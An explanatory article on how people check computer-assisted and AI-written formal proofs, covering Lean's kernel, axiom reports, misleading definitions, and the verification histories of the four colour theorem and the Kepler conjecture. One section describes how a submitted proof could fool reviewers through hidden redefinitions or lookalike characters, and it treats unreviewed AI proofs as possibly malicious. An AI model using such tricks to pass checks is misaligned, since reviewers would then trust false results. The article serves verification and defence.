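# Human checking of machine-generated proofs: where it failed and where it worked

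## What a machine-generated proof contains and who checks each part

A mathematical proof starts from agreed assumptions and reaches a conclusion through steps that each follow logically from earlier ones. For most of the history of mathematics, one person wrote a proof and others accepted it once enough competent readers had found no fault. But some proofs split into thousands of cases or run to millions of lines, too long for any referee to read in full. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have used computers for parts of such proofs, and engineers have done the same for proofs that a chip or program behaves as intended. People check some of the machine's output and trust the rest.

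How much human checkers have to trust depends on the kind of proof. In a *computer-assisted proof*, a program carries out part of the argument, usually a large case check, and people write the rest in ordinary prose. A referee can read the prose, but the program is harder to check because someone wrote it for this one problem. The referee must study the code, rerun it or trust its output. In a *formal proof*, the whole argument is written in a logical language exact enough for a program to check every step back to the *axioms*, the sentences accepted without proof. Programs for writing and checking formal proofs are called *proof assistants*, and examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light.

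Until recently, people wrote formal proofs slowly by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems now write formal proofs too. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. At the Kepler project's pace, one person would need about 500 years to write that much. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because machine-written proofs can be very wordy. Pruning cut one AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from roughly 500,000 lines to 200,000.

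Someone who spends years writing a formal proof uses its main definitions repeatedly and has many chances to notice a wrong one. Nobody has that familiarity with 13 million lines that appeared in 11 days. The guide to validating proofs in the Lean reference manual separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which may try to mislead the reader or exploit bugs, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This need not mean that the AI has bad intentions, only that the checks should be strong enough to catch deliberate cheating.

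### How a proof assistant works

Proof assistants rely on the fact that a proof is easier to check than to find. In the same way, finding the prime factors of a long number is hard, but checking them by multiplying them back together is easy, and the check doesn't depend on where the factors came from.

A person working in Lean mostly writes *tactics*, short commands that do things like simplify an expression or split a problem into cases. Tactics are programs, some of them complicated, and any user can add new ones. They cannot accept a proof, but they build a *proof term*, a complete record of the reasoning in a small core language. In that language, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". The *kernel*, a far smaller program than the rest of Lean, works out the finished term's type from the rules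 of the logic and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement the user set out to prove.

The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users don't have to trust tactics, because the kernel checks every proof term a tactic produces. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but a bad term would still have to pass the kernel's check. The same applies to an AI system that writes Lean, however it searches for a proof.

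Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion, and the Rocq manual describes Rocq's kernel in the same terms. Isabelle and HOL Light use an older scheme from the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which "theorem" is a protected data type and only the kernel's functions can create one. These systems don't need to keep the proof term. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, regards stored proof terms as a useless burden. Advocates of stored proof terms value them because another team can write a separate kernel, called an *independent checker*, and run it on the same proof.

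### Five parts that can be wrong

A kernel accepting a proof establishes less than people often suppose. A proof offered as a reason to believe something has five parts, and each part usually has a different checker.

| Part | What can go wrong | Who normally checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement, with its definitions | The sentence means something other than its readers think | A person |
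| Axioms and hypotheses | An assumption is false, or contradicts another | A machine lists the axioms; a person judges them and reads the hypotheses |
| Steps | A step does not follow | The kernel; in a computer-assisted proof, referees for the prose and sometimes a rerun for the program |
| Checking program | The program accepts a bad step | Its developers, and independent checkers |
| Match between model and world | The real device or program differs from its mathematical description | A person, with tests and measurements |

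The steps take up nearly all of the text, and in a formal proof they are the only part that people can leave to the machine to check. It doesn't matter if helper lemmas and definitions used only in the proof are ugly. People have to check the rest, which is much shorter but can still be long.

### The statement and its definitions

The *formal statement* is the sentence that the kernel checked, together with every definition the sentence depends on. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

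A wrong definition can change what a theorem means without making the logic inconsistent. Suppose someone defines "prime" as "odd number greater than 1". A definition like this only gives a short name to something the language could already express, so replacing the name with its meaning throughout a proof leaves the proof valid. If a proof using the definition reached 0 = 1, the expanded proof would reach it too, so the logic must already have been inconsistent. But "the product of two primes is prime" becomes provable, because the product of two odd numbers greater than 1 is also an odd number greater than 1. The kernel is right to accept the proof, but anyone who reads "prime" in the usual sense will come away believing something false.

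(Circular definitions are different. "Let x be x + 1" would give 0 = 1 at once, by subtracting x from both sides. Lean keeps such definitions out of proofs, and its kernel has separate rules for definitions that introduce new kinds of object.)

Lean doesn't stop a user from defining the rational numbers and calling them the reals. Mario Carneiro, a founder of Lean's mathematical library Mathlib, made this point in *What lean can't do*, a 2022 discussion on the Lean community's chat. He thought only a human or, "if you insist", a machine-learning system trained on human mathematics could check that definitions are what they are supposed to be.

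Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a two-line version in Lean. The opening line, `def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=`, announces the definition of a proposition with that name. The other line supplies its content:

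`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n+b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the proposition is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, start at 0. Readers may miss the error because many mathematicians start them at 1. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Another counterexample is a = 0 and b = c = 1, with any n ≥ 3. The version in Mathlib excludes these trivial solutions by requiring a, b and c to be nonzero.

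Lean compiles Buzzard's two lines without error because they only state a proposition, and Lean accepts the statement of a proposition whether or not it is true. People confuse stating a proposition with proving it often enough that *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, warns that defining and naming the statement 2 + 2 = 5 does not prove it. The checklist adds that a complicated formula named `TheRiemannHypothesis` may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

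Misstating Fermat's Last Theorem in this way is fairly safe. The statement is false, so any attempt to prove it will fail, and whoever is trying will soon find out why. A misstatement that happens to be true is worse, because the proof succeeds and nothing prompts anyone to recheck the statement.

People therefore have to read the statement, and how much work that takes varies enormously. Any mathematician who knows Lean can spot the missing condition in two lines. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, Buzzard reports that a proposed formal statement needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Lean also lets users redefine notation, so what looks like ordinary arithmetic in a file can mean something else. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes two further tricks: changing a definition so deep in the file's dependencies that no referee will look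 there, and using lookalike characters to hide the change.

Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator as a partial defence. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file that the proof's author cannot change. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement in that file. This stops a submission from substituting a different statement, but a person can still write the wrong statement in the trusted file, which the manual lists among the remaining risks. AI-written mathematics can also have a gap between the formal proof and the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the paper may argue differently or claim more than the formal proof does.

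### Axioms, hypotheses and "sorry"

Lean lets any user declare an axiom, and an axiom can make the logic inconsistent, which a definition like that of "prime" cannot. In an example from the manual's chapter on axioms, a user declares as an axiom that falsehood is true and can then prove 2 = 5 in one line.

The same chapter gives a subtler example, a proposed axiom about functions that take a list of any type of object and return a list of the same type. The axiom states that relabelling the items before applying such a function gives the same result as relabelling them afterwards. This holds in some programming languages, but Lean's mathematics allows a function that returns the empty list when the items are natural numbers and leaves every other list unchanged. With that function, the order matters when numbers are relabelled as objects of another type. The axiom therefore contradicts the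 rest of the system, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean has no general way to detect such contradictions.

Lean's `#print axioms` command, followed by a theorem's name, produces an *axiom report*, which lists the axioms that the proof uses directly and those it inherits from other theorems. For a small example called `nextOdd`, the report lists `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the standard axioms of Lean's mathematics. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal after grouping them. The community's checklist allows a finished proof to use only these three axioms.

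The axiom report also shows whether a proof is unfinished. Someone can type `sorry` in place of a lemma's missing proof, which is useful for sketching a long argument. Lean issues a warning but provisionally accepts the lemma and lets other proofs build on it. The word `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows. Lean's usual editor marks a finished theorem with two blue ticks, even if a lemma deep in its chain of dependencies still contains `sorry`. The axiom report will list `sorryAx` in that case. Another kind of entry marks a calculation done by compiled code instead of the kernel. A proof with such an entry also depends on the whole compiler being correct.

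The axiom report does not list a theorem's hypotheses, which are the "if" part of its statement. In the 2022 discussion, Yakov Pechersky showed a lemma with the hypothesis 1 = 2 and the conclusion 3 = 4. Lean accepted it and reported no axioms. Lean was correct to accept it, since anything follows from a false assumption, but the lemma is worthless because its hypothesis is never true.

A false hypothesis can be less obvious than 1 = 2. Suppose every theorem in a work assumes that all z are nonzero, when the author meant only that one particular z is nonzero. The assumption is false because zero is a counterexample, so any statement can be proved from it, including the negation of each result.

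Someone repairing Buzzard's version of Fermat could easily make this slip. The right repair adds the conditions a ≠ 0, b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 0, which limit the numbers the theorem covers. Adding the hypothesis "for all z, z ≠ 0" looks similar, but it is a claim about every natural number. Because that claim is false, the resulting statement has a one-line proof that uses none of the mathematics Andrew Wiles needed, and the axiom report is still clean.

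A careful reader of the hypotheses can catch this error. A machine can also help test for it. The reader asks for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once, and the kernel checks the example. No such example exists for the bad repair of Fermat. Passing the test shows only that the theorem applies to something, so a person still has to decide whether it applies to the cases that matter.

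### The checking program and the world outside

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs, including *soundness bugs*, which let false statements through. Lean's kernel had one in July 2026, which Lean's creator describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Users of a proof assistant seldom examine the kernel themselves and rely instead on its developers, its many other users, and independent checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of the four has a formal proof of its own consistency. That proof was checked by the official Lean kernel and assumes that a form of set theory is consistent, so anyone relying on it still has to trust that kernel and that assumption.

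Running several checkers leaves a user exposed only to faults that they share. Two teams may misread the same rule, or one may copy the other's code. Paulson is sceptical of using independent checkers and wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. However many checkers are used, the logic must be sound and the hardware must run the programs correctly. Still, the user is in a much better position than a referee facing a computer-assisted proof that relies on a checking program which may have had one user and one purpose. Thousands of proofs go through the same kernel, so work on finding its bugs benefits all of them.

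A theorem about a program, a chip or a neural network raises one more worry, which doesn't arise for a theorem about prime numbers. Its proof shows that a *model*, a mathematical description of the real thing, satisfies a *specification*, a formal statement of what the thing is supposed to do. The added worry is *model fidelity*, which is how well the model matches the real thing in the respects that the proof relies on.

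Even when a program is written in Lean itself, a proof that it is correct does not guarantee that it will run correctly. A user can prove that the program sorts every list correctly, and the kernel will check the proof. But the proof is about the program as a mathematical object, and the computer runs a file of machine instructions. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces Carneiro's list of what must go right between the two. The Lean compiler must translate the program into C without changing its meaning, and a second compiler must do the same from C to machine code. If a programmer has replaced a Lean definition with faster hand-written code, that code must agree with the definition. The operating system and hardware must then execute the result faithfully. These are all part of the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be right for the result to hold in practice but that the proof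 does not cover.

That case is easier because the model and the program start out as the same text. For a physical device, someone has to write the model separately, from circuit diagrams, data sheets or measurements, and the kernel never has access to the device. The same goes for a *safety certificate*, a proof offered with its specification and model as evidence that a system is safe. Even if every step of the proof is correct, people have to find out by other means whether the model describes the system they are about to switch on.

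## The four colour theorem, 1976 to 2005

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner may share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem with the help of a computer, and many mathematicians distrusted the proof for that reason. However, mathematicians had accepted an incorrect proof a century earlier that involved no machine.

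### Kempe's mistake

Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied mathematics under Arthur Cayley, published an eight-page proof of the four colour theorem in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879. As Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Kempe showed that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. He then removed that country, coloured the smaller map that remained, and tried to put the country back. If it has three neighbours or fewer, at least one of the four colours is free for it.

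Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and green countries form what is now called a *Kempe chain*. If the green neighbour isn't in this chain, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If the green neighbour is in the chain, the chain and the missing country form a closed loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. No chain of blue and yellow countries can cross that loop, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue.

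For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two such swaps at once. Each swap is fine alone, but the first can recolour countries in the loop that was supposed to contain the second. Kempe's whole argument could be read in one sitting, yet it took eleven years for the flaw to surface, when Percy Heawood pointed it out in 1890. Heawood rescued enough of the argument to prove that five colours suffice. Thomas notes in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that another proof, by Peter Guthrie Tait, also lasted eleven years, from 1880 until Julius Petersen pointed out a gap in 1891.

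### Reducible configurations

Appel and Haken's proof is easier to follow with the map redrawn as a graph. Each country becomes a point, called a *vertex*, and an *edge* joins two vertices if their countries share a border. The number of edges at a vertex is its *degree*, so a country with five neighbours becomes a vertex of degree 5. Adding edges never makes a graph easier to colour, so it is enough to colour *triangulated* graphs, in which every face is a triangle.

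Suppose the theorem is false. Then among all the maps that need more than four colours, at least one has the fewest countries. Four colours are enough for every map smaller than this *minimal counterexample*. Appel and Haken looked for a list of *configurations*, small patches of vertices with given degrees, that met two conditions:

- Every configuration on the list is *reducible*, meaning that it cannot occur in a minimal counterexample.
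- The list is *unavoidable*, meaning that every graph that might be a minimal counterexample contains at least one configuration from it.

If an unavoidable list of reducible configurations exists, there is no minimal counterexample and the theorem is true. Kempe's proof followed the same plan. His list consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours. It was unavoidable, but he had no valid argument that a country with five neighbours was reducible.

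George Birkhoff worked out a standard example of reducibility in 1913. Four vertices of degree 5 form a diamond, surrounded by a ring of six vertices. If a minimal counterexample contains the diamond, deleting the diamond leaves a smaller graph, which must therefore have a four-colouring. This gives the ring one of 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe swaps in the rest of the graph turn each of the other 15 into one that does. The whole graph can therefore be four-coloured, which contradicts the assumption that it needed five colours.

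A person can check 31 colourings, but a ring of 14 vertices, the largest that Appel and Haken needed, has 199,291. With John Koch, a graduate student, they wrote programs to check the colourings and used about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output by hand for one of the harder configurations would take a person working 40 hours a week about five years.

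For about a third of the configurations, Appel and Haken could not just delete the patch and had to replace it with a smaller one, according to Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009). The replacement reduces the number of ring colourings to deal with, but it can join a vertex to itself, which makes colouring impossible. Each replacement therefore has to be checked for this, and mathematicians have no single standard test.

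### The charge count

To show that their list was unavoidable, Appel and Haken used a method invented by the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. It gives each vertex a charge of 6 minus its degree, so a vertex of degree 5 has charge +1, one of degree 6 has charge 0, and one of degree 7 has charge −1. In any triangulated planar graph, the charges add up to 12.

Let the graph have V vertices, E edges and F faces, counting the outside as a face. Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2. Every face has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E. Replacing F with 2E/3 gives V − E/3 = 2, and multiplying by 6 gives 6V − 2E = 12. The total charge is 6V minus the sum of the degrees. The degrees sum to 2E because each edge has two ends, so the total charge is 6V − 2E, which is 12. In an icosahedron, for instance, all 12 vertices have degree 5 and each contributes 1.

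Because the total is positive, at least one vertex has positive charge and therefore has degree 5 or less. Kempe already knew this. Heesch's method, called *discharging*, derives more information from the total by moving charge between vertices without creating or destroying any.

Wilson illustrates it with a result that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904: if every vertex has degree at least 5, then some vertex of degree 5 has a neighbour of degree 5 or 6. Suppose this is false, so that all the neighbours of degree-5 vertices have degree 7 or more. Let each degree-5 vertex send one-fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours. The degree-5 vertices end at 0, and the degree-6 vertices stay at 0. A degree-7 vertex starts at −1. Its seven neighbours form a ring in which no two degree-5 vertices are next to each other, so at most three of them have degree 5, and the degree-7 vertex ends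 at −2/5 or lower. Vertices of higher degree stay negative for the same reason. No vertex now has positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

Appel and Haken's discharging procedure had 487 rules for moving charge, and they had to examine about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged vertices. They had run earlier versions on a computer, but when the method needed structural changes late in 1975, they carried out the final version by hand instead of rewriting the program. This let them make small adjustments as they went, but it left readers to check the whole case analysis by eye.

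### Who checked the proof and what they found

Appel, Haken and Haken's daughter Dorothea read each section over as they wrote it. Appel's daughter Laurel then spent a month on the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them misprints. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the remaining repairs took five days.

Haken took the quick repairs as a sign that the proof was stable. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls him saying that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find another to use instead. An earlier attempt depended on a single configuration. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if this configuration, the "horseshoe", was reducible by simple deletion. Heesch recognised it from his own list of such configurations, but Shimamoto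 asked for a recheck anyway. A 26-hour computer run showed that the list was wrong about the horseshoe, and the proof failed.

Replacing a wrong entry in Appel and Haken's proof would probably have taken a few days' work. That is a good reason to expect the theorem to be true, but somebody still has to find the wrong entry first.

The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* published the proof in December 1977. Appel and Haken chose the journal partly so that they could suggest referees, and the editor agreed to use the best people available. Frank Allaire, a rival who was close to a proof of his own, refereed the reducibility part. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in Montpellier going through it with him step by step. Few referees get so much help, but a referee who learns an argument from its author may also overlook the errors the author missed.

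Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student at Aachen, found a serious error in the discharging procedure that took Haken two weeks to fix. Schmidt's thesis, *Überprüfung des beweises für den Vierfarbensatz* (1982), or "Checking the proof of the four colour theorem", includes a discharging program that he wrote for the check. In the year he had, he verified about 40 per cent of the discharging part, according to Thomas, who takes the figure from Appel and Haken. *Four and More Colors of Mathematics* (2023) treats the repair as further evidence that any remaining problem could be fixed locally. But one serious error in 40 per cent of the discharging part is still cause for concern. If such errors were spread evenly, the other 60 per cent would contain one or two more, although a single error is very little to estimate from.

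News of the error grew into a rumour that the proof had collapsed. In 1986 the editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to respond. They blamed the rumour on a misinterpretation of Schmidt's results and explained the error. They also acknowledged that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail, since a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 microfiche pages with thousands of individual verifications. Their 1989 book, *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, corrected the errors found by then and printed the microfiche pages.

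Most of the suspicion had fallen on the computer. When Haken lectured in Toronto in August 1976, listeners suggested that an error might be hidden in the printouts. Yet apart from misprints, Wilson knows of only two faults in the published proof. Schmidt noticed one, in the part that people had worked out and checked by hand, and the other was a drawing error in one configuration. No comparable fault is known in the reducibility programs. This is some evidence that the programs were reliable, but it is weaker than it may seem, because Schmidt was checking the discharging and would not have found a bug in them.

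### Does a computer proof rest on an experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the best-known argument for distrusting the computer's part in the proof. He argued that mathematicians accept an ordinary proof by surveying it, which means going through it and seeing that each step follows, but that nobody could survey the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians instead have a program and a report of its result, which is only as reliable as the hardware and the programming. Tymoczko concluded that a well-designed experiment fills a gap in the proof, so mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience, as scientists know their results. He did not doubt the theorem, but he claimed that anyone who accepts it as proved has changed the meaning of "proof".

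He imagined mathematicians who come to trust a genius called Simon so completely that they write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, even if people have better evidence for trusting computers. *The colorful life of the four-color theorem* (2013), a tribute to Appel, records a similar jibe: how did relying on a computer differ from believing something because the mathematician John von Neumann said so? The objection about experiment also persisted after the first controversy. *Four Color Map Problem* (2000), an article for mathematics teachers, attributes it to mathematicians in general.

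Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had mixed up what a proof is with how people check one. In his view, surveying is one way to find out whether a proof is correct and running a computer is another, so the concept of proof need not change. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that the empirical element was nothing new. Ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and anyone who accepts a long calculation relies on the belief that whoever did it is reliable. Ted Swart, who had worked on the four colour problem with Allaire, thought the comparison favoured machines, since people tire and their attention wanders.

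Kempe's case supports the critics, because people surveyed his proof for eleven years without finding the error, so surveying is fallible evidence too. But Tymoczko's point still matters in practice, because whether people can survey a proof affects who can find a mistake in it. Heawood needed only Kempe's eight pages, while someone who doubts a 1,200-hour calculation needs a computer, the data, and either the original programs or time to write new ones.

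Other critics were concerned about understanding rather than errors. At a Royal Society meeting in 2004, where the refereeing of the Kepler proof also came up, Lipton heard Paul Cohen and other leading mathematicians argue that a proof should give insight, and that one nobody can understand gives none. That may be a good reason to want a better proof, but it doesn't suggest that the theorem is false.

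In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed using the computer more. He suggested running a program once and proving that it gives a positive answer only if the theorem is true. A proof-checking program could then check that proof. Nobody managed anything similar for nearly twenty years.

### A new proof that others could check

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas decided to convince themselves that the theorem was true. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) reports that they began by reading Appel and Haken's proof and very soon gave up. To recheck reducibility, they would have had to write a good deal of software and type in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. The hand-checked part bothered them more because it was extraordinarily complicated and tedious, and as far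 as they knew, nobody had ever independently checked all of it. They thought it would be easier and more fun to find their own proof, which took them a year.

The figure of 1,478 is one of several given for the size of Appel and Haken's list. Their 1976 preprint had 1,936 configurations. They then removed duplicates and any configuration that contained another on the list, since a graph that contains the larger configuration also contains the smaller one. This left 1,482 in the published version, which they later reduced to 1,405. Thomas and Steinberger both give 1,476, while Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994) give "some 1400" in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, the full account of the new proof.

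The large drops come from real changes to the list. Nobody seems to have explained the small differences between 1,476, 1,478 and 1,482, which may come from late deletions or miscounting. Copying errors do happen. Steinberger's later proof uses 2,822 configurations, but Wilson prints the number as 2,832. None of this threatens the theorem, because any unavoidable list whose members are all reducible is enough to prove it.

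The new proof follows the old plan with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Where deletion was not enough, the team made the smaller patch by shrinking at most four edges to points, which makes the safety check easy. They also wrote most of the unavoidability argument, about 13,000 lines, in a formal language so that a computer could check it. A person can check any one line, but Thomas admits that he and his co-authors lacked the persistence to check them all. The computer check took about 20 minutes, and the reducibility programs took about three hours.

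The team published the programs and data. Thomas reports that one of his students, Tom Fowler, verified the reducibility part and that another, Christopher Carl Heckman, wrote an independent version of the unavoidability part in a different programming language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar, wrote his own programs and confirmed both parts. Appel and Haken's proof never had a complete check of this kind.

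Robertson and colleagues conceded that they had not proved their compiler correct or their hardware infallible. They considered the risk tiny because a computer error would have to occur in the same way on every machine, compiler and operating system. They thought a person checking that many cases would be far more likely to make a mistake. Repeated runs are a good safeguard against faulty hardware, but they do not protect against a mistake in the program's logic, because a program that tests the wrong condition will give the same wrong answer everywhere. The students' separately written programs reduce that risk, and a proof that the program is correct would address it directly.

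### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, turned the argument of Robertson and colleagues into a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in Coq (now Rocq), with help from Benjamin Werner. Wilson dates the proof to September 2004, and other accounts date it to 2005.

The formal proof covered the programs. Gonthier wrote the reducibility test in Coq's own language and proved that any configuration that passes it is reducible. Coq then ran the test as part of checking the proof. Readers no longer had to check a separate program, because a flaw in the test's logic would have blocked the proof that the test was correct.

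Gonthier's proof also covered the step from maps to graphs. Earlier authors had mostly assumed this step, and Steinberger explicitly assumes it because the topological details would be too much of a digression. Gonthier stated the theorem for regions of the plane and proved the connection to graphs. Gonthier's *The Four Colour Theorem* (2008) describes a purely combinatorial theory of planar maps, with its own version of the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Kempe's argument relies on that fact whenever one chain blocks another. With the combinatorial version, Gonthier needed only minimal assumptions about topology.

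As Steinberger points out, people still had to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, and trust the proof checker. The definitions, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Four color theorem*, are short but need some thought. The regions of a simple map are connected open sets. A point is a *corner* if it belongs to the closures of at least three regions, where a region's closure is the region together with its boundary. Two regions are adjacent if their closures share a point that is not a corner.

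A reader can try these definitions on examples. If a pie is cut into seven slices, all seven meet at the centre, but the centre is a corner, so slices that meet only there are not adjacent. Without the exception for corners, the pie would need seven colours and the theorem would be false. Regions must also be "connected", because maps whose countries have detached territories can need more than four colours.

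A less obvious case is two countries that touch at a single point, with only unclaimed sea around it. That point belongs to the closures of only two countries, so it isn't a corner, and the definition makes the countries adjacent, whereas the usual informal rule would let them share a colour. The difference is harmless, because extra adjacent pairs only make the theorem harder to prove, and the usual version follows for ordinary maps. A definition that missed some real borders would have been worse, because Coq would also have accepted a proof of the weaker theorem.

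Gonthier's work leaves very little doubt about the theorem. But he formalised the later argument by Robertson and colleagues, so his work does not show whether Appel and Haken's discharging contains further errors. Schmidt verified about 40 per cent of that discharging.

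## The Kepler conjecture and Flyspeck

Referees approved Appel and Haken's proof before it appeared, but the twelve referees who spent years on a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up without certifying it. Thomas Hales, the main author of that proof, then led a project called Flyspeck to write a formal proof of the conjecture.

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement packs equal balls more tightly than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement, the *face-centred cubic packing*, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Mathematicians had reason to be wary by the time Hales had a proof, because Wu-Yi Hsiang of the University of California, Berkeley, had published a 100-page proof in 1993 and Hales had published counterexamples to it a year later.

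### The 1998 proof

Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their proof in August 1998. It had about 300 pages of text and relied on three large sets of computer calculations. They divided space into cells around the centres of the balls, which reduced a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours.

The simplest division of space gives each centre all the points closer to it than to any other centre. In the face-centred cubic packing, each cell is a rhombic dodecahedron. Other packings can contain a smaller cell, a regular dodecahedron, which rules out the easy proof that no cell is smaller than the rhombic one. A packing can therefore exceed Kepler's density around one ball, and a proof has to show that the surrounding balls always cancel the gain. Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that much of the work went into designing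 a better division.

The proof represents a ball's neighbours as a planar graph, with a vertex for each neighbour and edges between neighbours that are close together. Hales worked out conditions that the graph of any counterexample must satisfy, and called graphs that satisfy them *tame*. A Java program then produced a list of the tame graphs, with 5,128 entries.

For each graph on the list, the proof had to show that no set of balls could have that graph and also beat Kepler's density. The lengths and angles in such a set would obey nonlinear inequalities. These are hard to solve, so Hales replaced the nonlinear quantities with new variables. Suppose, for example, that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible because x + y would be at least 6. Computers are very good at solving systems of linear inequalities like this, known as *linear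 programs*, and the proof used about 100,000 of them.

The proof also relied on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, typically with up to six variables. Hales and Ferguson used *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges of numbers, because an inequality that holds at every tested point might still fail between them. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with the function x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. Over that range, arctan x lies between about 0.78 and 1.11, so subtraction puts the function between −0.11 and 1.22. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that the function is positive. It is too wide because the method lets the two appearances of x have different values. Using the function's derivatives narrows the range to between 0.108 and 0.927, which does prove it. If the range is still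 too wide, the program cuts the region into smaller boxes and tries again on each.

Hales, Harrison and colleagues, in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2010), count more than 50,000 lines of code for the proof by Hales and 137,000 by Ferguson, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the four colour proof by Robertson and his co-authors. Hales and Ferguson had written separate programs for the nonlinear inequalities and checked them against each other, which was a real safeguard, but outsiders found the code hard to follow. Interval arithmetic has to round the bottom of each range down and the top up, so the code changed the processor's rounding mode at least 400 times, and each change affected all later floating-point arithmetic. Some calculations were also hard to find. A search of the code's website for calculation 821707685, which the published text cites, returned nothing.

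### What the referees checked

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees, and most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) reports that the referees found no error but were only "99% certain" that the proof was correct.

The editors explained the basis for this confidence in a foreword to the published proof. The referees had checked specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct every time, and run some computer experiments. They were strongly convinced that the approach was sound and that it reduced the conjecture to calculations of a manageable size, but they did not vouch for the calculations. Avigad reports in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the referees warned the journal that they lacked the resources to review the code. The Java program that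 listed the tame graphs had more than 2,000 lines, and according to Hales and colleagues the referees gave it only a passing glance.

So the 99 per cent was a judgement based on spot checks. Spot checks can show that errors are rare, but a single serious error invalidates a proof. If one step contains such an error and the referees check a random tenth of the steps, they will miss it nine times out of ten.

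Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, wrote to Hales that the referees had not certified the proof and never would, "because they have run out of energy". He also wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led them to a definite answer. His letter appears in a book chapter on the National Academies website. The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005. *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

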